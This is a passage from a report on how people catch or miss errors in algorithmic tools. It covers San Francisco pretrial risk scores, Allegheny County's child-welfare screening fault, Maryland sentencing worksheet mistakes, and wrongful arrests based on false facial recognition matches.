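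San Francisco was still arguing about the accuracy of its assessments nine years after Mims's release. On 28 May 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court (2026) announced that it would end its partnership with the nonprofit, now called SF Pretrial, and move the work to the county's Adult Probation Department. The court complained that SF Pretrial had refused to hand over financial records and had sent judges inaccurate reports on people awaiting trial. Some described people as failing to check in when they were meeting every condition. SF Pretrial's chief executive signed all the reports, so judges could not question the employees who knew the defendants.

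The evidence on the risk scores came from the sheriff's office, which oversees SF Pretrial's contract. Its staff reviewed 22 Public Safety Assessments and found them 98 percent accurate, against a goal of 85 percent, according to a report by the city's budget analyst that the court quoted. In its *Response to San Francisco Pretrials' (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026), the San Francisco Superior Court objected that the sample covered 0.27 percent of the 8,134 assessments SF Pretrial completed in 2025. The court put the margin of error at 20 to 21 percentage points and suggested that 300 to 400 assessments would be a more usual sample.

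The court was right that 22 is too few, but its margin of error is somewhat misleading because it applies when about half the results are wrong. The uncertainty is smaller when nearly all are right, though still considerable. If a share p of all forms contained an error, the chance of drawing 22 clean ones at random would be (1 − p)²², which stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 13 percent. So even if the staff had picked the forms at random and found no mistakes, about 1,000 of the year's assessments could still have been faulty.

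It is unclear what the 98 percent measures. The staff may have counted individual answers. Twenty-two forms with nine answers each contain 198 answers, and three or four wrong ones would give 98 percent. The figure cannot be the share of forms without a mistake, because 21 correct forms out of 22 is 95 percent and 22 is 100 percent. If there were four wrong answers, each on a different form, 18 percent of the forms contained an error.

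The goal of 85 percent accuracy is very lenient. If each answer had an 85 percent chance of being right and mistakes were independent, only about 23 percent of nine-answer forms (0.85⁹) would be entirely correct. Mims's form may have had just one wrong answer out of nine, which would make it 89 percent accurate, enough to meet the goal.

The court had an interest in the dispute because it had already decided to replace SF Pretrial. The Adult Probation Department will use the same assessment, and its staff will have to read the same kinds of criminal records. Mission Local (2026) reported in June that the department had asked for $12.7 million a year, compared with SF Pretrial's $8 million. The Board of Supervisors would decide on any shift of city money.

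## Wrong scores whose effect was measured: child protection in Pennsylvania and sentencing in Maryland

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, researchers compared the risk scores that child-protection staff saw in nearly 11,000 calls with the scores they should have seen. More than half of the displayed scores were too low. The staff did not know this, but they still investigated the highest-risk families about as often as they would have with the correct scores. An earlier study in Maryland measured how judges responded to arithmetic mistakes that people, rather than software, had made in sentencing recommendations.

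### How Allegheny County scores a call

Allegheny County runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. State law requires an investigation when a caller alleges abuse. For suspected neglect and other lesser concerns, staff can investigate or close the call. The hotline received 15,768 reports in 2017, and 11,751 were of this second type, according to the county Department of Human Services (DHS) in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018).

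Staff had long been able to look up a family's records in a program called ClientView, but it held too much information to weigh consistently during a call. The tool's developers found that staff had been closing calls concerning one in four of the children whom the model would have marked for investigation. Staff had also investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases, and only 1 percent of those led to a child's removal within two years.

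In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. For each child, the tool takes more than 100 facts from county records, such as earlier child-welfare reports, jail bookings and publicly funded mental health treatment. The first version used two statistical models. One estimated the chance that a court would place the child outside the home within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The tool converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20 by dividing past cases into 20 equal groups, from lowest to highest risk.

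Staff saw only the highest score. In an example from Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), an older child scores 12 for placement and 15 for a new report, and a younger child scores 7 and 11, so the screen shows 15.

If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool also labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", meaning one that staff should investigate. The label was misleading, because investigation was only the default and staff could still close the call with a supervisor's approval. The county based the threshold on the placement score alone and set it to capture as many as possible of the children at heightened risk of death or near-fatal injury from abuse. Supervisors did approve closing some flagged calls, and staff investigated 63 percent of them in the tool's first year.

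### Zeros in place of family histories

The tool's live database queries sometimes returned zero when the records held a higher number or a "yes". For example, the model's input could show no earlier reports for a mother who had four.

The models were logistic regressions, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results to get the logarithm of the odds. As an invented example, suppose each earlier report adds 0.3 and a family with four reports has an estimated 30 percent chance of a placement. If the query wrongly returns zero reports, the total falls by 1.2 and the estimated chance drops to about 11 percent. The real fault worked in the same way. A false zero could also raise a score. For 45 percent of families, receiving public benefits such as food assistance was associated with a lower score, so losing that fact would probably have made them look riskier.

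Just before the launch, researchers checked that the county's computers produced the same scores as their own. They used historical data, which may be why they missed a fault in live queries. The fault lasted until February 2019, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022). By then the county had been using a second version of the tool for about two months.

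De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from corrected data and published the counts below in a 2022 analysis. The counts cover 10,946 calls from August 2016 to December 2017 in which staff had a choice.

| Displayed score | Flag due and shown | Flag due but missing | Flag shown by mistake | No flag due or shown | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too low | 333 | 1,682 | 1 | 3,820 | 5,836 |
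| Correct | 498 | 223 | 7 | 1,730 | 2,458 |
| Too high | 60 | 53 | 33 | 2,506 | 2,652 |
| Total | 891 | 1,958 | 41 | 8,056 | 10,946 |

Only 22 percent of the displayed scores were exactly right, and 69 percent of the flags that should have appeared were missing. A wrong placement score could keep a flag from appearing even when the displayed score was correct, because the displayed score could come from the other model.

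Most of the errors were small, and only about 10 percent of the scores were off by more than five points. Some of the differences were unrelated to the fault, since the facts of a case can change after the call, for example when staff identify a different person as the perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought such changes mattered less than the zeros.

### How staff responded to the wrong scores

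In their 2020 study, De-Arteaga and colleagues first checked whether staff were using the scores at all, since staff who ignored the scores would also ignore the errors in them. They compared decisions made before the tool was introduced, from January 2015 to July 2016, with later decisions, up to December 2017. They excluded calls without a score, calls that the law required staff to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation. The remaining 11,802 calls concerned 27,575 children.

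Staff investigated about 45 percent of calls both before and after the tool was introduced, but they chose different ones. The share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent among calls that deserved a flag and fell among calls with low and moderate scores.

The main test compared how often staff investigated calls that displayed similar scores. Among calls displaying 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the rest, so they were not simply following the number on the screen. Even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, staff were as likely to investigate a call that should have been flagged as one that was.

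Later events suggest that these were good decisions. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to open a case and offer the family services. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest. The investigators could not see the scores, so the scores did not directly influence which cases the county opened.

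Staff did much less to correct scores that were too high. They were less likely to investigate calls with overstated scores only when the displayed score was among the highest.

The 2020 study also reported that staff investigated 66 percent of all flagged calls but only 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. This is the most direct evidence that staff followed wrong recommendations less often than correct ones, but it is weak because the 2022 count found only 41 mistaken flags in the same 17 months. With so few calls, the 57 percent figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance. The evidence on scores that were too low is much stronger because it rests on thousands of calls.

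The staff made up for many errors without noticing them. Cheng and Chouldechova write that the screeners did not know about the fault. A call that displays a score of 13 but should display 17 usually concerns a family with more troubling records than a call that correctly displays 13. A screener who reads those records will be more worried and more likely to investigate, even without suspecting that the score is wrong.

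### Signs of automation bias where a flag appeared

The 2022 analysis used a regression to compare calls with the same correct score, accounting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 70 percent higher than when it was right. Fully correcting for the error would only have made the odds equal. The likely reason for the difference is that the fault affected families with particular kinds of records, who may have been at greater risk than even the correct score indicated. When staff investigated calls whose displayed score was too low, the county was also more likely to offer services or reopen an old case.

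Mistaken flags had a different effect. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for a wrongly flagged call as for a similar call with a correct score and no flag, and the resulting investigations were less likely to lead to services. Both results would be expected if automation bias was leading staff to open unnecessary investigations because of the flag. De-Arteaga and colleagues described this as a slight tendency. With 41 calls, the difference in odds did not meet their threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.02, against 0.01).

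This finding and the 2020 finding that staff resisted mistaken flags can both be true, because the two analyses made different comparisons. The 2020 analysis compared wrongly flagged calls with all flagged calls, while the later one compared them with similar calls that had no flag. Staff could have followed wrong flags less often than right ones and still investigated some families only because a flag appeared.

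The approval rule may explain why flags had more influence than scores. A screener could disregard a low score just by recommending an investigation, but had to persuade a supervisor to disregard a flag. Even so, Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff investigated only 61 percent of flagged calls between December 2016 and November 2018.

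The county has since added a default in the other direction, toward closing calls. Under the current rules (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), staff see the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number when the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child is under 16. When the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, they see "low-risk protocol", and the software preselects closing the call. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. But between 2016 and 2019, no one had to override a default to investigate a family with a wrongly low score. If zeros entered the data again, the software would now recommend closing the call for some of those families, and it is unclear whether staff would correct as many errors.

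### Why the low scores did little damage

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested several reasons for the staff's success. Staff heard the call, they could open the records, and many had screened calls before the tool existed. Researchers have directly tested only the last explanation.

Cheng and Chouldechova divided 76 screeners by experience. Eleven were senior, with at least 300 calls before the tool arrived and 300 after. Sixteen were junior and had started after it arrived. The other 49 were mostly temporary staff. The senior screeners were no better than the others at making up for scores that were too low, which suggests that experience without the tool was not essential. Among unflagged calls with the same displayed score and similar allegations, the investigation rate was higher when the score was too low, by 14 percentage points for senior screeners, 15 for junior ones and 14 for the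 rest.

Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely overall. Each extra point was associated with a rise of about 1.1 percentage points in their chance of investigating, compared with 0.8 for senior screeners. The test does not show that an office could do without experienced people, because the junior screeners worked alongside senior colleagues and supervisors, who may have taught them how to read the records. Nobody has studied an office where all the staff learned the job with the tool.

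Access to the records is a more convincing explanation. The fault changed the model's input but left the databases intact, so ClientView still showed the four earlier reports that the model had counted as zero. Staff could therefore check the score independently. Officials in Washington's schools had no such check, and many of Michigan's fraud investigators had only the averaged wages that the software used. Unlike Michigan's reversal rates, the Allegheny figures include the cases that staff dismissed, because researchers had the correct score for every call in the study.

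The order of work probably helped too, because screeners took the call and entered the details before generating the score. In a February 2017 survey by the county's evaluators, more than 60 percent of screeners said they rarely or never searched the records further when the score was high. Some had already searched, and others saw no point because they thought the score used the same data. They were wrong whenever the fault occurred, since the data had not reached the model. So most of the correction probably came from what staff had learned before they saw the score. However, only about 18 people seem to have answered the survey, since its percentages are mostly multiples of one eighteenth.

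In the same survey, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said they often did. Some of them were probably seeing scores affected by the zeros. But a score can also seem wrong because the screener disagrees with it, and a screener can't tell from one odd score that a query is faulty. In August 2018 the county described plans for a function that would let staff report surprising scores to the research team, who could then look for a pattern.

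The tool showed scores without the facts behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that listing those facts might have exposed the fault, since a screener would have seen "0" beside a family with a long history. But they also thought staff might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. Showing the facts did not help with the San Francisco bail score, where the form included the wrong answer about jail and nobody in court caught it.

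Another, less flattering explanation is that the scores had little influence on decisions. Cheng and Chouldechova estimated that a call with a displayed score of 20 was only about 15 percentage points more likely to be investigated than an otherwise identical call with a displayed score of 1. Half of the screeners surveyed had confidence in the tool's ability to assess risk. Treating a score as one consideration among many limits the damage from its errors, but also limits the benefit when it is correct. Staff overrode about a third of the correct flags as well as many of the wrong ones. Some of those overrides were surely sensible, because the tool used no information from the call itself, but nobody knows how many.

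### Errors that staff may have missed

The 2022 analysis found that staff closed about 23 percent of the calls that deserved a flag, whether or not it appeared. At that rate, they closed about 450 of the 1,958 calls whose flags were missing. In some of these, staff may have acted on the algorithm's error without noticing it. But because they closed a similar share when the flag did appear, a correct display might not have changed many of those decisions. Studies of averages cannot identify the individual calls in which the error mattered, and no investigator visited the families to find out whether closing the call had been a mistake.

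The recalculated score is also correct only in the sense that the formula ran on the right data. It is still a fairly rough forecast, so a screener who departed from it was not necessarily wrong. If one child who was later placed outside the home and one who was not are picked at random, the model's first version had a 70 percent chance of giving the higher score to the child who was placed, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

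The fault could also have made the staff look racially biased to an auditor. Cheng and Chouldechova found that, among calls with the same displayed score, staff investigated those about Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than those about white children. But the fault had inflated white children's scores more often than Black children's. Once the researchers accounted for the direction of the error, the difference shrank to 0.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

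### Arithmetic mistakes in Maryland sentencing

Maryland's judges receive a worksheet that turns the facts of a case into a recommended sentence. The worksheet is an algorithm under this report's definition, but the people who filled it in, not software, made the mistakes in this study. Judges were free to depart from the recommendation, as the state's sentencing commission wrote in its manual that the guidelines "are not mandatory" (MSCCSP, 2003).

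Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, looked for cases in Maryland's circuit courts in which the recommended sentence did not match the facts on record. Research on sentencing had long faced the problem that a judge who gives the recommended sentence may be following the recommendation or may simply agree with it. The mismatches solved this problem because they appeared to be human errors unrelated to what the judge wanted. If two defendants have the same facts but an error gives one a lower recommendation, a difference in their sentences suggests that the recommendation influenced the judge.

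The study found that mistaken recommendations influenced sentences in drug and violent cases, even though the guidelines were only advisory. In violent cases, judges tended to follow recommendations that were too low and discount those that were too high. This asymmetry did not appear for property and drug offences, which are simpler and more common.

Mistakes were also less common for the offences that courts saw most often, and among court professionals who completed more worksheets. This is compatible with the Allegheny finding on experience, which was about whether experienced people were better at making up for errors that came from elsewhere.

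The Maryland mistakes come closer to a true experiment than Allegheny's zeros, which affected some kinds of families more than others. But they do not show whether the judges noticed them. A judge who gave a light sentence after a recommendation that was too low may have missed the mistake, or may have already wanted a lighter sentence and used the low figure to justify it. Lawyers may also have contributed, because each side has a reason to challenge only the mistakes that hurt its case, although the prosecutor at Lamonte Mims's bail hearing missed a mistake that hurt the prosecution.

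Allegheny's hotline screeners resisted scores that were too low, while Maryland's judges, in violent cases, resisted recommendations that were too high. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that screeners would rather investigate a safe family than miss a child in danger. If judges in violent cases were reluctant to add years to a sentence, both groups were rejecting errors that went against their inclinations and accepting more of the errors that did not. Their willingness to override the tools would then be a good safeguard against errors in only one direction.

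The mistakes had little effect on the time Maryland's prisoners served, because parole boards counteracted most of the guidelines' remaining influence. Allegheny County has a similar second stage for scores that are too high, because the investigator who visits the family decides without seeing the score. But when staff close a call because of a score that is too low, nobody visits, and the county may not look at the family again unless someone makes another report.

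## Arrests after false facial recognition matches, 2020 to 2026

Police in Michigan, Florida, North Dakota, Kentucky and other states have arrested people because facial recognition software wrongly linked them to a picture of a suspect. Officers usually checked the match in some way before the arrest. In more than half of the known cases, they showed photographs to a witness, who picked the same wrong person. This check did little to correct the error, because the software had selected the person for looking like the suspect.

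### How a face search works

A face search starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person that often comes from a security camera. The software turns the face into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features. It compares this template with those of identified people, such as everyone in a database of mugshots or driver's licences, and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then returns a candidate list with the highest score at the top.

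A Detroit police employee testified that the department's facial recognition searches could return anywhere from 10 to 500 candidates, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024). The ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, filed the brief in support of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested.

A search ranks someone first even if the culprit is not in the database. The top candidate is then the innocent person whose photo is most similar to the probe image, and nothing in the scores shows that the culprit is missing. Operators can set a minimum score to shorten the list, but a close enough lookalike will still pass. Even when the culprit is in the database, they may rank far down the list or be left off it if the probe image is blurred or badly lit.

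Large databases contain many lookalikes. Suppose a system wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. A search of a database of eight million people makes eight million comparisons, so it will produce about 80 false matches (8,000,000 ÷ 100,000). If the culprit is in the database and the software finds them, the list will have about 81 people on it, but otherwise everyone on the list will be innocent.

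The error rate in this example is invented, but police do search databases of that size. The mugshot database used in Woodruff's case held more than five million photos. A Florida system called FACES held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) of Robert Dillon, a Florida man who sued over his arrest.

In Dillon's case a sergeant reported "a 93% match on facial features". That figure was a similarity score, which measures how close two face templates are, not the chance that Dillon was the culprit. Some systems use a scale up to 1,000 instead of a percentage, and a score of 930 would probably have sounded less like a probability.

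The chance that the top candidate is the culprit depends on how likely the culprit is to be in the database, which the score does not measure. Suppose the culprit is in the database in 50 percent of searches, and the software ranks the culprit first in 80 percent of those. The top candidate will then be the culprit in 40 percent of all searches (0.5 × 0.8). If the database holds only mugshots and the culprit has never been arrested, the top candidate cannot be the culprit, however high the score.

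An analyst usually looks through the list and decides whom to report to the investigator. Research cited by the ACLU found that people make mistakes about half the time when deciding which faces on a candidate list match the probe image. Dillon's complaint gives an average error rate of about 30 percent for professional examiners on simulated tasks. The investigator may see only the face the analyst chose, not the others that resembled the suspect.

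False matches are also more common for some groups. In 2019 federal tests cited by the ACLU, the gap varied with the software and the kind of search, but at worst the software misidentified Black and Asian people about 100 times as often as white men. The ACLU noted in 2024 that the wrongly arrested person was Black in nearly every known American lawsuit over a false match.

### Robert Williams and Detroit's new rules

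In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The security video was dim, and the cap hid part of his face. The following March, an examiner at the Michigan State Police ran a still from the video through a face search and picked out an old driver's licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a Detroit suburb. The report to Detroit police warned that the match was only an investigative lead and not grounds for an arrest.

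Both the state's and Detroit's software could return years-old photos without alerting the user that newer ones existed. The ACLU, whose lawyers later represented Williams, learned of this weakness through his lawsuit.

Detroit police put Williams's photo in a "six-pack", a line-up of six photographs. The other five photos showed people who were not suspects, and a detective testified that these came from "photos that we had saved, lots of photos of people". Police showed the line-up to a security contractor who had not been in the shop during the theft and knew the thief only from the video. She picked Williams. Her choice added almost no evidence beyond the software's match, because she had compared the same video with the same lookalike.

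According to the ACLU, police applied for an arrest warrant based solely on the face match and this identification. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

Detectives questioned Williams the next day and showed him the still from the shop. He held it next to his face and said it was not him. By his account, one detective then said to the other, "I guess the computer got it wrong." Nobody had compared the picture with Williams in person before he was in custody, though doing so took only seconds. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

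Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024. It paid him $300,000, according to the Associated Press article *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*, and agreed to new police rules. Before officers show a witness a photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence beyond a face match connects the suspect to the crime. To seek a warrant or make an arrest, officers need "additional independent reliable evidence" as well as a face match and a line-up. The city also agreed to review earlier cases in which its officers had used a face search to get a warrant.

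The first rule would have kept Williams's photo out of the line-up, and the second would have blocked the warrant even if the photo had been included.

### Porcha Woodruff and the lookalike line-up

Detroit police made a similar mistake three years after Williams's arrest. While investigating a carjacking, they obtained petrol station video of a woman they suspected of taking part. In the image used for the facial recognition search, she was looking to one side and her hat hid her forehead and eyebrows. The search returned 73 candidates, and police pursued one of them, Porcha Woodruff, whose picture in the database dated from 2019.

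An officer put Woodruff's old photo in a line-up with five hand-picked photos of other people, and the carjacking victim picked Woodruff. Police arrested her in February 2023 while she was getting her children ready for school. She was eight months pregnant and spent 10 hours in jail. The ACLU writes that the investigating officer realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody.

Unlike the contractor in Williams's case, the victim had met the culprits, so his memory was a separate source of evidence. But the line-up was a poor test of that memory, because the software had searched millions of photos for a face like the suspect's, while the officer had looked for fillers by eye. Woodruff was therefore likely to resemble the suspect more than any filler did, whether or not she was guilty.

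The percentages below illustrate the damage. All are invented except the starting 40 percent, which comes from the earlier example of a top-ranked candidate.

| | Suspect found by other means | Suspect found by a face search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a witness picks the suspect if guilty | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that a witness picks the suspect if innocent | 10% | 60% |
| Effect of being picked on the odds of guilt | 8 times higher | 1.33 times higher |
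| Chance of guilt before the line-up | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of guilt after the witness picks the suspect | 84% | 47% |

In the second column, the witness's pick barely changes the odds, because witnesses choose an innocent lookalike almost as often as they choose the culprit. This is true even if the witness is as honest and confident as in the first column.

Better fillers would help. Margaret Bull Kovera, an expert in Williams's case, wrote that fillers who look unlike the culprit make a witness more likely to pick an innocent suspect. The other 72 people on Woodruff's candidate list would presumably have looked more similar, though police could not have been sure they were all innocent. Detroit's police chief conceded in August 2023 that going straight from a face match to a line-up could taint the line-up "by presenting a person who looks most like the suspect".

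Woodruff sued the officer who prepared the warrant and lost. On 5 August 2025, federal judge Judith Levy wrote that the arrest and the time in jail "are troubling for many reasons", but found that Woodruff had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the level of evidence the law requires for an arrest. The officer had not been immediately aware of any evidence that ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. Woodruff's lawyer, Ivan Land, said she planned to appeal.

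The ACLU had argued that a tainted line-up could not establish probable cause. Levy's decision shows how hard it can be to win damages on that argument when a victim has identified the suspect and the officer knows of nothing that contradicts the victim. The decision also gives officers little reason to look for contradictory evidence. Detroit's rules partly address this by requiring further evidence before an arrest, whatever the officer knows.

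### Two arrests by way of Jacksonville, Florida

Robert Dillon alleges in his lawsuit that an officer had evidence pointing away from Dillon and left it out of the warrant application, a more serious accusation than Woodruff's. The account below comes from his complaint.

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach twice asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next day an officer found him on the restaurant's security video and photographed the computer screen with a phone. The photographs show his face turned to one side and partly in shadow. Dillon's lawyers believe that the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, circulated these photographs instead of the video, and that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office used them for the face search.

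The search produced the "93% match" to Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. His lawyers say there is no sign that O'Connell asked how many other candidates the search had returned or what their scores were.

Police then showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who had worked that night but had been too busy to follow what the man was doing. She wrote that she was 100 percent sure the man was Dillon. She had also told O'Connell that the man was a regular customer, which was very unlikely to be true of Dillon, who lived 300 miles from the McDonald's. Nobody showed the girl any photographs.

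O'Connell had several independent checks available but, according to the complaint, did not use them. The man had collected food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered through the restaurant's app, which requires an account linked to a payment method, phone number or email address. Those records could have been used to identify him. If he was a regular, older security video might also have shown his face more clearly.

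The complaint describes other evidence as known and omitted:

- O'Connell asked for licence plate reader records for Dillon's two vehicles over three days. No reader in the county had recorded either one.
- He phoned Dillon, who said that he had never visited Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Dillon recalls the reply as "I'm convinced it's you."
- He knew that the manager had called the man a regular and that Dillon lived in Fort Myers.

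None of this reached the judge. The plate records were weak evidence by themselves, since cameras do not cover every road and Dillon could have travelled in another car. His denial was also weak evidence, since guilty suspects deny accusations too. But O'Connell could have compared the scar with the video, and the distance from Fort Myers was a strong reason to doubt the manager's identification.

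If the allegations are true, O'Connell noticed the evidence of an error and disregarded it. Judge London Kite, who signed the warrant on 1 August 2024, is closer to an official who missed the software's mistake. The judge had the authority to refuse the warrant, but saw a 93 percent match and a witness who had chosen the same man, which looked like two separate pieces of evidence. A deputy arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get bail. Prosecutors later dropped the charge.

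The complaint also describes the arrest of Jalil Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina. It says that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office relied on a wrong face match and a photo line-up in a car theft investigation, had him extradited to Florida, and held him for nearly three months. Prosecutors dropped all charges in May 2026. An obvious independent check was whether Richardson was in Jacksonville at the time of the theft. The complaint alleges that police made the arrest without meaningful corroboration, but it doesn't specify what evidence they had or what cleared him, so it is unclear whether the officers missed signs of the error or ignored them.

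Dillon and Richardson each lived far from the crime. This is to be expected of false matches from a large database, because a lookalike may live anywhere the database covers.

### Angela Lipps and the Fargo bank frauds

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Elizabethton, Tennessee, says she had never been to North Dakota before police took her there as a prisoner. In April and May 2025, a woman had used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from bank accounts in Fargo. According to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*, the software that led to Lipps was Clearview AI, a commercial face search service.

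The police department in neighbouring West Fargo ran the search while investigating a similar case, using its own software on the suspects' fake identity cards, as Ratanpal (2026) reported for MPR News. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also included the surveillance images from the banks, according to IBTimes UK's *AI News*.

This mattered because the photo on a fake card may not show the person who carries it. The software could have correctly recognised the face on a card and still led police to someone who had never entered the bank. Like the San Francisco sergeant who assumed a colleague had read the whole licence plate, the detectives relied on a comparison nobody had made. KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy* quotes police chief Dave Zibolski as saying that other people had come to the department's attention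 after it submitted the surveillance photos.

A Fargo detective compared Lipps with the suspect and reportedly wrote in court documents that she appeared to match in facial features, body type and hairstyle. This check had the same weakness as a line-up, since anyone the software selects for facial resemblance will tend to have similar facial features. O'Neal, writing for FindLaw, reports that Zibolski has maintained that the charges rested on more than the face match.

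Lipps's bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds, and her court-appointed lawyer used them to get the charges dropped. Since the detectives were investigating bank fraud, they could presumably have sought the same records before asking for a warrant. Nobody from the department contacted Lipps before her arrest. The detectives seem not to have looked for evidence that would clear her, and these accounts contain no sign that they saw such evidence and suppressed it, as Dillon alleges happened in the Florida case.

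A judge signed the warrant on 1 July 2025, and US marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July. She spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail, partly because the authorities there did not tell North Dakota until October that they were holding her. She left jail in Fargo on 24 December, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). She had been in jail for 163 days, just over five months, although some reports give six months.

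The department first defended its safeguards, but on 24 March 2026 Zibolski apologised to the public and said of errors, "we've made a few in this case for sure", according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). He did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. She sued the city and Detective Lucas Heck that September. Her lawyer, Dane DeKrey, told Ratanpal that the authorities had refused to state that she was not involved (*Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, 2026). By early December, Fargo had asked the federal court to dismiss the $10 million suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

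### Alain Vizcay Osorio and the Kentucky ruling

In 2024 police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, had identified him with facial recognition. Osorio, who has sued, alleges that Kilmer relied on nothing else and did not adequately investigate his identity before the arrest. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque.

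On 6 November 2026 federal judge Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also declined at this stage to give Kilmer qualified immunity from damages.

Part of the reasoning was Meredith's finding of "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he had identified Osorio. O'Connell was also accused of incomplete disclosure, but Kilmer does not appear to have had contrary evidence to disclose. In both cases, the judge had to check the officer's conclusion using only what the officer chose to include.

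Meredith's ruling is compatible with Levy's dismissal of Woodruff's lawsuit. Meredith was deciding whether Osorio's allegations were enough for his case to continue, while Levy was deciding whether the evidence gathered in Woodruff's case was enough for hers to continue. More importantly, a victim had picked Woodruff from a line-up, while Osorio alleges that nobody corroborated his facial recognition match.

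What counts as corroboration is unsettled. If an identification from a lookalike line-up is enough, police could satisfy Meredith's principle with a check that is likely to repeat the software's mistake, and the principle would not have protected Woodruff, Williams or Dillon. Detroit's stricter rules expressly treat a match and a line-up together as insufficient. According to Dillon's complaint, Indiana is the only state with a similar prohibition.

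### How many wrongful arrests are known

Published counts of these arrests differ, mainly because some counts are older than others. A January 2025 entry on the AI Incident Database's *Florence Kentucky Police Department* page refers to at least eight people. In June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* gave the figure as "over a dozen", and ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* gave it as 15.

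Dillon's complaint, from the following month, also refers to 15 known cases. It names 15 people, counting Willie Lynch, whom Jacksonville officers arrested in 2015 over a $50 cocaine purchase. Lynch is the most doubtful name on the list. He maintained that the match was false, but he could not get enough information about the search to challenge it. The complaint does not name Osorio, so adding him makes 16 people, or 15 without Lynch.

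The increase since January 2025 includes both new arrests and old ones that took years to become public. Most arrests on the complaint's list that became public after that month happened in 2024 or later. But police arrested Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman wanted in Maryland, in June 2021, and her case became public only in April 2026.

All of these counts are minimums, because people who don't know about a face search can't report a false match. The ACLU cites a Washington Post investigation that obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations involving face searches by police departments in 15 states. It found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. Some known cases are also hard to count. In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) describes an innocent 38-year-old whom the Jacksonville sheriff's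 officers arrested. Payne calls him only "Nick", and a judge ordered his record expunged, so it is unclear whether he is already on the list under his real name.

### The case for face searches as a source of leads

Police who use face searches argue that a lead can be useful without being reliable. Detectives follow up anonymous tips, many of which are wrong, to find out which are right. When police have a picture of the culprit but no name, a face search can narrow millions of possible suspects to a few dozen.

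Police have also used facial recognition successfully. In June 2018, police in Anne Arundel County, Maryland, used a face search to identify the man who had just killed five people at the offices of the Capital Gazette newspaper. Conditions were unusually good because the gunman was already in custody. Police could use a clear photo of him, and the arrest had not depended on the software.

The numbers also support using a match as a lead, provided that the next check doesn't depend on appearance. In the earlier example, a search of eight million people produced 80 innocent lookalikes. If one in 200 people in the database lives near the crime, police should expect fewer than one of those lookalikes (80 ÷ 200 = 0.4) to live nearby. A candidate who lives nearby therefore deserves attention, while one who lives 300 miles away is much more likely to be a coincidence. Distance is less informative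 for crimes such as bank fraud, whose perpetrators may travel, but police can check payment, phone and work records instead.

James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said in 2020 that if police used facial recognition software alone to identify people, "96 percent of the time it would misidentify". His figure was an offhand estimate, not a measured error rate, but it is a good argument for treating matches only as leads.

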